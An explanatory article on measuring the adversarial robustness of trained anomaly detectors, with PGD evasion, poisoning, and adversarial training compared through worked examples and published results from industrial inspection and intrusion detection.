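# Measuring the robustness of already-trained anomaly detectors without retraining them, and how this differs from adversarial training

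## What an anomaly detector is and how a trained one can be deceived

An anomaly is an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality" (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, 2020). Anomaly detection is the task of finding such observations. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, network operators to notice intrusions, and factories to spot damaged parts on a production line.

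Examples of anomalies are usually scarce and rarely cover the kinds that may appear later. Most detectors therefore learn from normal data alone, or from data presumed to be mostly normal, and flag departures from the learned pattern as suspicious. Normal data follow some distribution with density $p^+(x)$, and anomalies lie where that density is low. Nobody knows $p^+$ in practice, so a detector can only estimate where the density is low. The estimate can be badly wrong where the training data provided little information. Ruff and colleagues mention, for instance, that the compression inside deep neural networks may leave "blind spots" among the possible inputs. An attacker can search for such places to hide an anomaly from the detector.

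### Scores, thresholds and errors

An anomaly detector gives each input $x$ an anomaly score $A(x)$. A higher score means a less normal input. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It misses an anomaly when an anomalous input scores below the threshold, and it raises a false alarm when a normal input scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed anomalies.

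The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A card company that blocks a card at every alarm will anger customers with false alarms, while a first screening for thyroid disease can tolerate many of them, because further tests will clear the healthy patients. When there are no labelled anomalies to tune the threshold on, a common rule is to set it at a high percentile of the scores on the training data. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) uses the 95th percentile, which puts the false-alarm rate near 5% if scores on new normal data are similar to those on the training data.

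Suppose a test set holds five normal inputs with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four anomalies with scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the detector flags scores above 0.45, it catches all four anomalies and raises one false alarm, for a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm but misses two anomalies, so the detection rate falls to 50%. A detection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. Evaluators usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, set the threshold on normal data to match, and report the share of anomalies caught at that threshold.

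The other common figure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. The example has 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs. The anomalies at 0.5 and 0.6 each score below the normal input at 0.7, and every other pair is in the right order, so the AUROC is 18/20, or 90%. Perfect ranking gives 100%, guessing gives 50%, and 0% means that every anomaly scores below every normal input.

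AUROC can change without any alarm changing. If an attacker lowers the score of the anomaly at 0.9 to 0.65, it also scores below the normal input at 0.7 and the AUROC drops to 85%, but a detector with a threshold of 0.45 still raises the alarm.

### Families of detector

How a detector computes its score determines how an attacker can go about lowering it. The simplest case to attack is probably the autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. An encoder $E$ squeezes the input into a short code, and a decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the input from that code. After training on normal data the network should rebuild normal inputs well and anomalies badly, so the score is the reconstruction error:

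$$A(x) = \|x - D(E(x))\|^2$$

(Principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, does the same thing with linear maps.) The approach has a known weakness even without an attacker. Barusco, Borsatti and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* that such models sometimes reconstruct the anomalous region accurately, so the error stays low. The whole formula is differentiable, so a tester can use standard software to compute how the score responds to a small change in any part of the input.

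Nearest-neighbour detectors keep a store of normal examples, called a memory bank, and score an input by its distance to the $k$ closest entries. In image inspection, the entries usually represent patches, which are small squares of an image. A large pretrained network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its features, and the bank stores the features of normal patches. PatchCore is the standard example. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies a variant of PatchCore that scores each patch by the distance to its single nearest entry, then scores the image by the mean of the largest 1% of these distances. For an image of 1,000 patches, that is the mean of the ten largest distances, so a small defect is enough to raise the score. The stored examples are as much a part of this detector as the network's weights.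 They also complicate an attack, because changing the input can change which entry is nearest, which makes the gradient jump.

One-class models learn a region that encloses the normal data. The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the data. Deep SVDD, a related neural method, trains a network $\phi$ to map normal inputs close to a fixed centre $c$, and its simplest version uses $\|\phi(x) - c\|^2$ as the score. *Meta-classification of one-class classification models using ranking correlation and nearest neighbor* (2026) groups one-class score functions by whether they use a boundary, a distance, a probability or an auxiliary task. An ensemble combines several one-class models into one decision, for example by averaging their scores. An attacker then has to lower the combined score, and deceiving a single model may not be enough.

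Isolation forests work on tables of numbers and need no notion of distance. The method builds many binary trees, each on a random subsample of the data. Every node picks a feature and a cut-off at random and splits the data there, until the points sit alone. A point far from the crowd ends up alone after few splits, and a point in the middle of it needs many. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026) gives the score as

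$$s(x,n) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}$$

where $E[h(x)]$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate $x$ and $c(n)$ is the number to expect in a tree built from $n$ points. For $n = 256$, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A point that takes 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores about 0.76. *RIFT* (2026), which proposes a competing method, still describes isolation forest as a strong general-purpose baseline. Its score moves only when a feature crosses one of the cut-offs and is flat everywhere else, which leaves an attacker no slope to follow.

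Where labelled faults exist, an engineer can also train an ordinary classifier on normal and anomalous data and use its predicted probability of an anomaly as the score. Ruff and colleagues would not call this anomaly detection in the strict sense if the labelled anomalies were representative of all anomalies, which they say is rarely the case. The distinction matters less for a robustness test, because a classifier used this way has a score and a threshold like any other detector.

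Barusco and colleagues describe two further families of detectors for image inspection. Teacher-student detectors score the disagreement between a fixed network and a second one trained to imitate it on normal images only. Normalizing flows estimate the probability density of normal features directly.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that an attacker computes so that the detector misjudges the altered input $x + \delta$. The change must not affect whether the input is actually anomalous, a condition that *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) states explicitly for images. Repairing a scratched part, for example, does not deceive the detector, because the part is no longer anomalous.

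The usual way to enforce the condition is to cap the size of $\delta$ at a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Two measures of size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. Limiting it to $\epsilon$ lets the attacker alter every number at once, each by up to $\epsilon$. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, so under an L2 limit, a large change to one number leaves less room to change the others.

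A common L-infinity budget for images is 8/255 (about 0.031). A standard digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which most software rescales to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most eight levels, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

The same budget of 8/255 allows much less change under L2, so a budget can be interpreted only if its norm is stated. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. Changing all of them by eight levels produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 12.2, whereas changing just one value by eight levels uses up an L2 budget of 8/255.

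### Projected gradient descent on an anomaly score

The standard way to search for a damaging perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Against a classifier the attack works on the classifier's training loss. Cao and colleagues adapt it to detectors by working on the anomaly score itself. They label each test input $y = +1$ if it is normal and $y = -1$ if it is anomalous, and maximise $y \cdot A(x)$. That raises the scores of normal inputs and lowers those of anomalies. Under an L-infinity budget the update is

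$$x_{n+1} = P_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_n + \alpha \cdot y \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x A(x_n)\right)\right\}$$

and it runs as follows:

1. Start from the unaltered input, $x_0 = x$.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x A(x_n)$, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each number in the input increases.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and reverse the signs if the input is an anomaly.
4. Move every number by the step size $\alpha$ in the resulting direction.
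5. Project back into the budget ($P$ in the formula). Any number that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the edge of the allowed interval, and pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

The L2 version divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each component, and its projection shrinks $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ whenever $\delta$ is longer than $\epsilon$.

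A toy detector with two features illustrates the attack. It computes the score $A(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and flags inputs that score above 1, so it flags an anomaly at (1.0, 0.5), which scores 1.25. The attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04. Both entries of the gradient are positive, so each step subtracts 0.04 from both features. The first step reaches (0.96, 0.46), with a score of 1.13, and the second reaches (0.92, 0.42), with a score of 1.02. The third would reach (0.88, 0.38), which is outside the budget, so the projection moves it back to (0.90, 0.40). The score there is 0.97, and the detector passes the anomaly as normal. Under an L2 budget of 0.1, the attacker's best move is straight towards the origin, which lowers the score only to 1.04, so the detector still flags the anomaly.

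This loop changes only the input. The detector's weights, preprocessing, stored examples and threshold stay the same, and a detector kept fixed in this way is called frozen. Adversarial training uses the same kind of loop but then updates the weights on the attacked inputs. PGD needs the gradient, so its basic form assumes that the detector is differentiable and that the attacker has full knowledge of it. Attacking isolation forests, or detectors that the attacker can only query, requires other methods.

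### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Sensors produce noise, so it is useful to test a detector by adding random noise to its inputs and watching the scores. This test is a poor measure of robustness to an attack, because an attacker picks the direction that does the most harm, while noise is usually assumed to favour no direction.

A chosen perturbation can change the score far more than random noise of the same size. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the score changes by roughly $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. If every number in the input moves by $\epsilon$ with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. If the attacker chooses each sign to match the gradient, the contributions all add up, and the change is $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. When the $d$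 entries of the gradient are all about equally large, the second change is $\sqrt{d}$ times the first. For the 224-by-224 image, that is a factor of 388 at the same L-infinity budget. Real gradients are less even and real scores are not linear, so the true factor will differ, but a detector can tolerate random noise of eight levels per pixel and still fail under a chosen perturbation of one level.

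### Evasion and poisoning

Using PGD to alter an anomaly when the detector is in use is a form of evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion alters the inputs to a trained model, while poisoning inserts or modifies some of the data used to train it. NIST counts any altered test input that changes a prediction as evasion. For an anomaly detector, the main case is an anomaly altered to pass as normal. An attacker can also push normal inputs over the threshold to cause false alarms, and the sign of $y$ determines which of these two changes PGD makes.

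An attacker can poison a nearest-neighbour detector by adding the features of a defective part to its memory bank. Later defects of the same kind then closely match a stored example and get low anomaly scores, without any perturbation of the input. Unnoticed faults in the training data, which Ruff and colleagues call contamination, have a similar effect. In much of the older literature, such as work on robust principal component analysis, "robust" refers to training on contaminated data, not to handling inputs altered at the time of use.

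A test on a frozen detector can measure only evasion. To measure poisoning, the tester would have to corrupt the training data and retrain the detector. Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate in detectors that keep learning after deployment, such as the inspection systems Barusco and colleagues study, which learn new product types as a factory introduces them. An input that evades such a detector may later enter its training data, and a test of the frozen detector applies only to the version tested.

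## How measuring robustness differs from adversarial training

Adversarial training and measuring robustness both involve searching for the perturbation within a budget that harms the detector most, but only adversarial training changes the detector's weights. The two are easy to confuse because papers that propose an adversarially trained detector usually also measure its robustness, often with the same kind of attack used in training.

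### The two problems as formulas

Let $\theta$ stand for a detector's weights and $\ell(x, y; \theta)$ for its loss, a number that grows as the detector does worse on an input $x$ with true label $y$. When PGD attacks an anomaly score, the loss is $y \cdot A_\theta(x)$. A measurement takes the weights $\theta_0$ of the finished detector and $n$ held-out inputs, which played no part in training, and estimates

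$$R(\theta_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \ell(x_i + \delta,\, y_i;\, \theta_0)$$

$R(\theta_0)$ is the average, over the test inputs, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation of each input can cause. Suppose all the test inputs are anomalies, and the loss is 1 when the detector passes an input as normal and 0 when it raises an alarm. Then $R(\theta_0)$ is the success rate of the best possible attack within the budget, as a share of all the anomalies tested.

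Adversarial training places a second search around the first:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \ell(x_j + \delta,\, y_j;\, \theta)$$

The $m$ inputs now come from the training data, and the weights are the unknown. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) states both problems in much this form for image classifiers. Engineers solve the outer problem in small steps. They attack a batch of training inputs using the current weights, adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked batch, and go on to the next batch. Every adjustment changes the gradients, so the attack has to start again.

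Suppose a detector computes $A(x) = x_1 + c\,x_2$, where $c$ is its only trainable weight and lies between 0 and 1. A normal input is at (0, 0) and an anomaly at (0.5, 0.1). The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2 to raise the normal input's score and lower the anomaly's. At $c = 1$, the normal input moves to (0.2, 0.2) and scores 0.4, while the anomaly moves to (0.3, −0.1) and scores 0.2, so their ranking reverses. Measuring robustness ends with this finding and leaves $c$ at 1.

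Adversarial training sets $c$ to 0, the value that keeps the anomaly's score as far as possible above the normal input's after the attack. The attacker can change the second feature by more than the 0.1 that separates the two inputs, so the detector does better under attack if it ignores that feature. With $c = 0$, the attacked anomaly scores 0.3 and the attacked normal input scores 0.2, so the anomaly correctly ranks higher. On unaltered inputs, though, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5.

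### Weak attacks and retrained detectors

PGD rarely finds the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the loss, so the loss it finds is usually lower than the true maximum. Measuring robustness with a poor attack therefore makes the detector look more robust than it is. Adversarial training with a poor attack produces weights that withstand similarly poor attacks but may leave the detector vulnerable to stronger ones.

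Suppose that the search in the toy example gets stuck and moves each feature by only 0.02 of the permitted 0.2. The gap between the anomaly's score and the normal input's score is then as follows:

| Weight $c$ | Unaltered inputs | Weak attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.20 |

A tester who tries the weak attack on the detector with $c = 1$ finds a gap of 0.52 and reports that the detector is robust. An engineer who trains with the weak attack chooses $c = 1$ because 0.52 is larger than 0.46, and so builds a detector that the full attack defeats. Anyone who then measures that detector with a better attack will discover the engineer's mistake, but no later stage checks the tester's result.

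This is one reason to use a stronger attack for measurement than for training, and computing time is another. Every PGD step requires a gradient, so a ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to each weight update, and a thousand-step attack would make most training too slow to be practical. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) and *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) both train image detectors adversarially with ten steps and measure their robustness with 1,000. The budget may also differ between training and measurement. Mirzaei and colleagues train with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 but measure at 2/255 on high-resolution images.

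Adversarial training produces a detector but does not measure its robustness. Earlier robustness figures apply to the old weights, so the new detector has to be measured separately. The tester has to compute new perturbations for it, because the old ones exploit weaknesses that the retraining was meant to remove, and reusing them would overstate the new detector's robustness. The tester also has to set the threshold again, because retraining can shift every score. A threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate before may give 1% or 30% afterwards.

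A company that buys a detector can measure its robustness with a labelled test set and access to the detector's gradients, and some attacks don't need the gradients. To retrain it adversarially, the company would need the training data, the training code and enough computing power to run an attack inside every training step.

### Does the deployed function change?

A procedure modifies a detector, rather than only measuring it, if it changes the deployed function. That function includes everything that turns a raw input into a score and a decision, from the preprocessing to the threshold. If every possible input still gets the same score and decision, the detector is still frozen, no matter how much computation the tester did or whether they trained another network. A procedure can also modify the detector without training anything.

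Training a surrogate network for the attack does not change the detector. Khan and Krawczyk study a nearest-neighbour detector whose gradients are too noisy for PGD, so they train a small network to predict its distances and compute the attack on that network. They train it on 50 normal images, none of which are among the detector's stored examples. The detector does not use the surrogate to compute its scores, so this is not retraining, even though the surrogate has its own weights, training data and loss.

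Changing the stored examples of a nearest-neighbour detector alters the function it computes, even though no weights change. Removing members from an ensemble also alters the function. Moving the threshold is slightly less clear-cut, because it changes the detector's decisions but not its scores. A previously measured AUROC remains valid after the threshold moves because it doesn't depend on one, but a previously measured attack success rate does not.

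Defences that act on the input or on intermediate features also change the function the detector computes. Khan and Krawczyk's defences, PatchShift and FeaturePurifier, do this, although they leave the large pretrained network unchanged. A defence advertised as "training-free" may therefore involve no retraining of the backbone, but the resulting detector still needs a new robustness measurement.

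### A purifier in front of an unchanged detector

Cao and colleagues tried one such addition and found that it fails for a reason peculiar to anomaly detection. They combined CFA, a detector that scores images by comparing their features with those of normal images, with DiffPure, a purifier developed to protect classifiers. DiffPure relies on a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images. It first adds random noise to the input $x_0$:

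$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

Here $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the number of steps $t$ grows, so more steps leave less of the original image. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the detector scores the cleaned image. An adversarial perturbation is small, so the added noise should mask it, and the diffusion model should not restore it.

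Purification makes sense for a classifier, because a purified picture of a cat still looks like a cat. But a diffusion model trained on normal images tends to rebuild what normal images contain, so when it purifies a picture of a scratched metal part, it removes the scratch as well as the perturbation. The detector then receives a picture of an intact part and correctly scores that picture as normal. Cao and colleagues show an example in which DiffPure removes both the perturbation and a colour defect from an image of leather.

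They measured the combination at an L-infinity budget of 2/255 on MVTec AD, a benchmark of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial objects and materials. Each cell in the table gives the clean AUROC (on unaltered inputs) followed by the robust AUROC (after the attack), both as percentages.

| Purification steps (of 1,000) | Toothbrush category | Mean of 15 categories |
|---|---|---|
| none (CFA alone) | 100 / 0 | 99.2 / 0.2 |
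| 5 | 93.6 / 32.2 | 93.2 / 22.7 |
| 25 | 95.0 / 47.8 | 89.6 / 42.4 |
| 50 | 87.5 / 50.6 | 85.3 / 50.3 |
| 100 | 74.7 / 34.2 | 78.7 / 53.2 |
| 200 | 47.5 / 9.4 | 68.3 / 50.0 |
| 300 | 36.4 / 19.7 | 63.0 / 49.6 |

With 25 steps, the toothbrush detector still has an AUROC of 95.0% on unaltered images, but enough of the perturbation survives to bring it down to 47.8% on attacked ones. With 300 steps, the AUROC on unaltered images is 36.4%, worse than guessing. The averages are less extreme, but the best robust AUROC is still only 53.2%, about what guessing would give, and the setting that achieves it lowers AUROC on unaltered images by more than 20 points.

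Cao and colleagues then used this erasure to detect anomalies. Their detector, AdvRAD, purifies the image and uses the difference between the original and purified versions as the anomaly score, so a defect that the diffusion model repairs now raises the score. AdvRAD reached 93.9% on clean MVTec AD images and 81.1% under attack at the same budget, so adversarial training is not the only way to get a more robust detector. But AdvRAD is a different detector from CFA, so the owner of a CFA system can't use these figures to judge that system.

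### Why adversarial training needs invented anomalies

Adversarial training comes from classification, where the training data contain examples of every class. A detector that learns from normal data alone can train on attacked normal inputs, which may reduce false alarms under attack. But it never trains on attacked anomalies, which are what most users care about.

Cao and colleagues tried adversarial training on only the normal images in BTAD, a dataset of three industrial products, again with a budget of 2/255. CFA's robust AUROC rose from 15.2% to 26.4%, while its clean AUROC fell from 94.3% to 88.4%. The robust AUROC of FastFlow, a detector based on normalizing flows, fell from 11.7% to 4.9%, and its clean AUROC fell from 92.8% to 91.9%.

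Mirzaei and colleagues avoid the problem by making anomalies out of normal images. Their method, COBRA, applies at least two severe distortions chosen at random, such as rotating the image, shuffling its pieces or pasting one part over another. A small network then computes features of the distorted image, and a statistical model of the normal training images gives the probability of those features. COBRA accepts the image as an anomaly if it is less probable than about 95% of the normal training images, and otherwise distorts it again.

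The detector trains on normal and synthetic images, all under adversarial attack. The loss is lower when the detector gives similar features to two mildly altered views of the same image and different features to an image and its distorted copy. An ordinary contrastive loss would also push the features of any two normal images apart, which makes it harder to keep normal features in a compact region. On MVTec AD, the detector reached 58.7% robust AUROC with the ordinary loss and 75.1% with the complete method.

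The invented anomalies contribute even more. When Mirzaei and colleagues removed them and adapted the rest of the method, scores on MVTec AD fell from 89.1% clean and 75.1% robust to 57.6% and 10.8%. The results also depended on how the anomalies were made. Rotation alone gave 61.4% and 12.9%, hardly better than using no invented anomalies, while cutting and pasting gave 86.2% and 70.8%. On CIFAR-10, where the anomalies are photographs of other kinds of object, rotation did nearly as well as the full method, and the robust AUROC was 50.3% even without invented anomalies. Choosing the distortions means guessing what real anomalies will look like, and the robustness gained probably depends on that guess.

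PatchGuard, by Nafez and colleagues, makes smaller and more local anomalies. It uses a pretrained classifier to find the object in the image, picks a point on it, and distorts a tilted rectangle around that point. Each side of the rectangle is 5% to 30% of the corresponding side of the image. Because the location of the distortion is known, PatchGuard can label every patch of the image as normal or anomalous and train the detector to locate defects as well as detect them. An extra loss term encourages the network to spread its attention over many patches, so that a few altered patches have less influence. On MVTec AD, that term raised the robust AUROC from 60.7% to 71.1% and lowered the clean AUROC from 89.3% to 88.1%.

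### What adversarial training gains and what it costs

The table gives percentages for MVTec AD under 1,000-step PGD. The figures at 2/255 come from Mirzaei and colleagues, and those at 8/255 come from Nafez and colleagues. GLASS is an existing detector that generates synthetic anomalies during its ordinary training.

| Detector | Adversarially trained | Budget | Clean AUROC | Robust AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
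| PatchCore | no | 2/255 | 99.1 | 7.2 |
| COBRA | yes | 2/255 | 89.1 | 75.1 |
| PatchCore | no | 8/255 | 99.1 | 3.9 |
| PatchCore | yes | 8/255 | 92.3 | 14.3 |
| GLASS | no | 8/255 | 99.9 | 6.7 |
| GLASS | yes | 8/255 | 84.2 | 26.7 |
| PatchGuard | yes | 8/255 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

Adversarial training improves robustness greatly for COBRA and PatchGuard, the two methods designed around it, but only slightly for the older detectors. PatchCore lost 6.8 points of clean AUROC and reached a robust AUROC of only 14.3%. GLASS lost 15.7 points and reached 26.7%, so generating synthetic anomalies is not sufficient by itself. The two newer methods perform similarly on a wider range of data. COBRA averages 84.1% clean and 65.8% robust AUROC over ten other datasets, and PatchGuard averages 89.3% and 74.1% over eight datasets including MVTec AD.

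COBRA's 75.1% does not show that it is more robust than PatchGuard, because PatchGuard's attacker had four times the budget. Two older adversarially trained detectors appear in both papers and give an idea of how much the budget matters. ZARND had a robust AUROC of 30.1% at 2/255 and 11.0% at 8/255, and PrincipaLS had 24.4% and 10.6%. Each detector's clean score was nearly the same in both papers. This comparison is still rough, because another detector, DRÆM, scored higher at the larger budget (5.1%) than at the smaller one (1.3%). The larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so a perfect attack could not have produced that rise.

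A similar check casts doubt on some of COBRA's results. An attacker can leave the inputs unchanged, so the true worst-case AUROC cannot exceed the clean AUROC. Yet COBRA scores 60.7% clean and 84.9% under attack on the carpet category of MVTec AD, and 92.8% clean and 96.4% under attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Either the attack helped the detector on these data or the figures contain an error. Capping the carpet result at its clean value lowers COBRA's MVTec AD average only slightly, from 75.1% to 73.5%. A more serious concern is that the same attack may have been too weak on other categories without raising the score above its clean value.

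The loss of performance on unaltered inputs deserves more attention than the papers give it. Both describe it as slight and worth accepting. Measured by AUROC, PatchCore ranks 0.9% of the pairs of normal and anomalous images on MVTec AD in the wrong order, while COBRA misranks 10.9%, about twelve times as many. On carpet and pills, COBRA's AUROC on unaltered images is 60.7% and 57.7%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

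Adversarial training accounts for only part of the difference, since PatchCore also benefits from a large pretrained network, while COBRA trains a small one from scratch. Mirzaei and colleagues provide a fairer estimate by replacing adversarial training with ordinary training in COBRA's pipeline, which raised clean AUROC from 84.1% to 90.7%. Adversarial training is therefore a poor choice for a factory that expects no attacker, but a factory that does expect one can hardly rely on an ordinary detector with a robust AUROC near zero.

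The name of a method does not identify a particular trained detector, as Khan and Krawczyk's comparison shows. They reran PatchGuard on MVTec AD at 8/255, this time with a 20-step attack, and obtained 92.7% clean and 68.3% robust, where Nafez and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 71.1%. The attack settings cannot explain the 4.6-point difference on unaltered images, so the two groups must have tested different trained copies or prepared the data differently. Neither pair of figures can safely replace measuring a third copy.

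### Retraining network intrusion detectors

Researchers don't need to invent anomalies when they have labelled ones. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, September 2026) studies such a case in network intrusion detection systems, which classify records of network traffic as normal or malicious. Alatawi trained fifteen detectors, including decision trees, linear models and neural networks, on 6.3 million records. About 82% of the records were normal, and the rest covered twenty kinds of cyberattack.

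One of the fifteen detectors, a neural network, also served as the surrogate. Alatawi altered malicious records with eight evasion methods, computing every perturbation against that network, and then ran all fifteen detectors on the altered records. Each detector's attack success rate was the share of these records that it classified as normal. Up to this point, the study measures robustness without changing the detectors.

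Alatawi then retrained the detectors with about 821,000 altered records added to the training data. The average attack success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.25, though the abstract gives a baseline of 0.41, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Success rates after retraining varied widely between attacks. PGD and its one-step relative FGSM, which follow the surrogate's gradient, succeeded at rates of only 0.05 and 0.03. The L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, still succeeded at a rate of 0.39. ZOO, which estimates gradients from repeated queries, succeeded at 0.44.

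Another defence produced nearly the opposite pattern. When Alatawi combined several of the original detectors into ensembles without adversarial training, the Carlini-Wagner attack had a success rate of only 0.09, but PGD had a success rate of 0.98. Testing with PGD alone would have made adversarial training look like a near-complete success and the ensembles look useless, while testing with the Carlini-Wagner attack alone would have favoured the ensembles.

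Retraining changed the task as well as the weights. The original detectors labelled records as normal or attack, and retraining added a third label, adversarial, for malicious records that an evasion method has altered. A retrained detector can therefore catch an altered record by recognising traces of the alteration, without getting any better at detecting the underlying malicious traffic. Alatawi showed that such traces exist by training another classifier to name the evasion method behind each altered record, which it did correctly 97% of the time. The added label also complicates comparisons based on Alatawi's composite Robustness Index, which averages performance over two classes before retraining and three afterwards.

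Alatawi tested the retrained detectors only on altered records made against the original surrogate, using the same eight methods that supplied the training examples. The 0.25 therefore measures how well the detectors withstand the kinds of perturbation they were trained on. An attacker who builds a surrogate of the retrained detector, or uses a ninth method, could do considerably better. The same limitation applies to Alatawi's best result, an adversarially trained ensemble with an average attack success rate of 0.03. Its rate was zero for every method except ZOO, where it was 0.27.

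### What requires a training run

The effects of poisoning depend on how a detector learns, so a test of a frozen detector cannot measure them. Let $T(D)$ be the detector that a training procedure $T$ produces from data $D$, and let $D'$ be the same data after an attacker has corrupted them. The harm done by the poisoning is

$$\text{performance of } T(D) \;-\; \text{performance of } T(D')$$

If a frozen detector was trained on corrupt data, a test may reveal that it misses certain anomalies. But without a version trained on clean data for comparison, the tester cannot tell whether poisoning or poor training is to blame.

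In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues had to train hundreds of detectors to compare the effects of clean and corrupted training data. They trained eleven kinds of detector on normal sensor data from a water treatment testbed, then trained them again after corrupting the data in one of three ways: adding randomly chosen attack records, adding the attack records closest to the average normal state, or adding noise to some of the normal records. The corruption ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training set. With three random seeds for each combination, this took 33 training runs on clean data and 396 on corrupted data. All the test inputs were unaltered, so the study does not measure evasion.

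The team compared F1-scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and run from 0 to 1. They set every detector's threshold on clean data. Scores fell most for detectors that depend on close neighbours. With 1% of random attack records added, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.848 to about 0.335. The score of the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, fell from 0.876 to about 0.398.

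Isolation forest lost nothing in its worst case, and principal component analysis lost 0.045. Both started lower, at 0.733 and 0.813, so choosing by clean performance alone would have favored the detectors most easily degraded by poisoned data. Resistance to poisoning also doesn't imply resistance to evasion, so isolation forest's stability here doesn't show how it would handle a malicious record altered to look normal.

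Jung and Szyller's audit of November 2026 also requires access to training, though its purpose is to study evasion. The audit plants deliberately mislabelled examples, called canaries, in the training data of an image classifier. It works as follows:

1. The auditor trains a reference classifier and uses it to find training images that lie close to a boundary between two classes.
2. The auditor replaces the correct label of each chosen image with the most likely wrong one.
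3. The auditor trains a new classifier on the modified data, using the defence under examination.
4. Among the canaries for which the classifier has learned the wrong label, the auditor counts how many return to the correct label under a perturbation within the budget.

Jung and Szyller applied this to adversarially trained classifiers of small photographs, with 1% of the training images as canaries and a budget of 8/255. Under standard adversarial training, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified test images, while 91.10% of the learned canaries returned to their correct label, most of them at half the budget. The audit also distinguished defences that performed similarly under the ordinary attack. With the training method TRADES, the ordinary attack's success rate was 38.65%, but only 64.29% of the canaries returned to their correct label.

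The gap between 36.82% and 91.10% is less alarming than it looks. A canary is a single mislabelled image near a boundary, probably surrounded by correctly labelled images of the same class, so a small change to the image should restore the right answer. The 91.10% rate shows that the defence protects such isolated points poorly, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary inputs. The audit would also need redesigning for most anomaly detectors, because a detector that learns from normal data alone has no labels to swap. And because the canaries are added before training, the auditor never examines the classifier already in service. In this experiment, the classifier trained with canaries was 81.16% accurate on unaltered images, against 84.22% for the one trained without them.

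## Stating what the attacker wants, knows and can reach

A detector's measured robustness depends heavily on how much the simulated attacker knows. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested five neural-network intrusion detectors on an industrial testbed that mixes liquids. Their attacker was a program that learned by trial and error when to disturb the process without setting off an alarm. With little knowledge of the detectors, it lowered their recall (the share of attacks they catch) by 17% to 28%. With partial knowledge the loss was 29% to 69%, and with full knowledge it reached 99.95%.

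These figures mean little without a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and may change. Testers should write it before they run an attack, because it determines which attacks count as valid.

### Hiding anomalies or causing false alarms

NIST (2025) sorts attackers' goals into integrity violations, availability breakdowns and privacy compromises. Hiding an anomaly or causing a single false alarm is an integrity violation, because the detector gives the output the attacker wants instead of the correct one. A flood of false alarms that locks customers out of their accounts is an availability breakdown. An attacker can also disrupt a service with inputs that take unusually long to process, which NIST calls an energy-latency attack. Privacy compromises include model extraction, in which the attacker tries to learn the details of a model. Against an anomaly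 detector, extraction is mostly a first step towards evasion.

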